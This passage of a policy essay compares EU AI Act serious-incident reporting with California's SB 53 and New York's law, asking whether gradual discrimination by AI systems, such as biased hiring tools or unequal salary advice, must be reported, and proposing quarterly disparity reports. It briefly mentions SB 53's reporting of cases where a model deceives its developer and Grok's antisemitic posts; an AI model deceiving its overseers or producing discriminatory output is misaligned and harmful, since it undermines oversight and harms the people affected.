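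Draft guidance that the European Commission published in September 2025 supports this reading. Its examples of serious incidents include an AI selection procedure that discriminates against qualified applicants, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. An incident can count even if a person relied on the system but made the final decision. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* notes that financial companies face additional reporting under the AI Act only for incidents that involve fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan approvals.

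Latham & Watkins report that the deadline falls to two days for a "widespread infringement". The Act's definition of this term, quoted by the European Commission (2025), includes breaches of EU law that harm the collective interests of individuals. A biased hiring tool used in several countries might therefore have a much shorter deadline than one used by a single employer.

Providers of hiring tools probably don't have to report such incidents under Article 73 until 2 December 2027. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules for hiring systems until then, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* from AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* doesn't list Article 73 among the postponed sections, but that provision applies only to high-risk systems.

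Maria's assistant is not a high-risk system when she asks it for advice at home, so Article 73 doesn't cover her case. Its provider may have a separate duty under Article 55 to report serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk. But it is much less clear that unequal salary advice breaches a fundamental-rights obligation than that a discriminatory hiring decision does. Raman and colleagues observe that the EU's code of practice for these models prioritizes serious incidents and malfunctions over the combined effect of many biased outputs. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office now has sole authority over systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, so the Office would probably have to decide Maria's case.

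The American definitions are much narrower. California's SB 53 requires companies to report deaths or injuries resulting from unauthorised access to a model or loss of control over it, harm from a "catastrophic risk", and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If a million women each lost $2,000 in pay, their losses would total $2 billion, but this would be neither property damage nor a single incident. New York's amended law closely follows California's.

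Grok's antisemitic posts wouldn't meet these definitions either, although they were sudden and public. The California and New York definitions therefore exclude discrimination, whether sudden or gradual, unless it leads to one of the listed dangers. Other laws may still apply to discrimination, but they don't require a company to report what its monitoring finds.

Even under the EU's broader definition, a deadline that starts when the company becomes aware of the incident is hard to apply to a disparity that emerges slowly. A provider might become aware when a chart first triggers an alarm, when a larger test confirms the gap or when lawyers conclude that it is illegal. Fifteen days would leave time for only two more weekly batches of tests. A company could also avoid the deadline by not looking for disparities, although the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor those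 systems after release.

Regular reports would solve some of these problems. A provider could publish its measured gaps every three months, with their uncertainty and the number of requests tested, whether or not any amounted to an incident. The provider would then gain nothing by delaying when it became aware of an incident, and outsiders could see a gap growing before it crossed a legal threshold.
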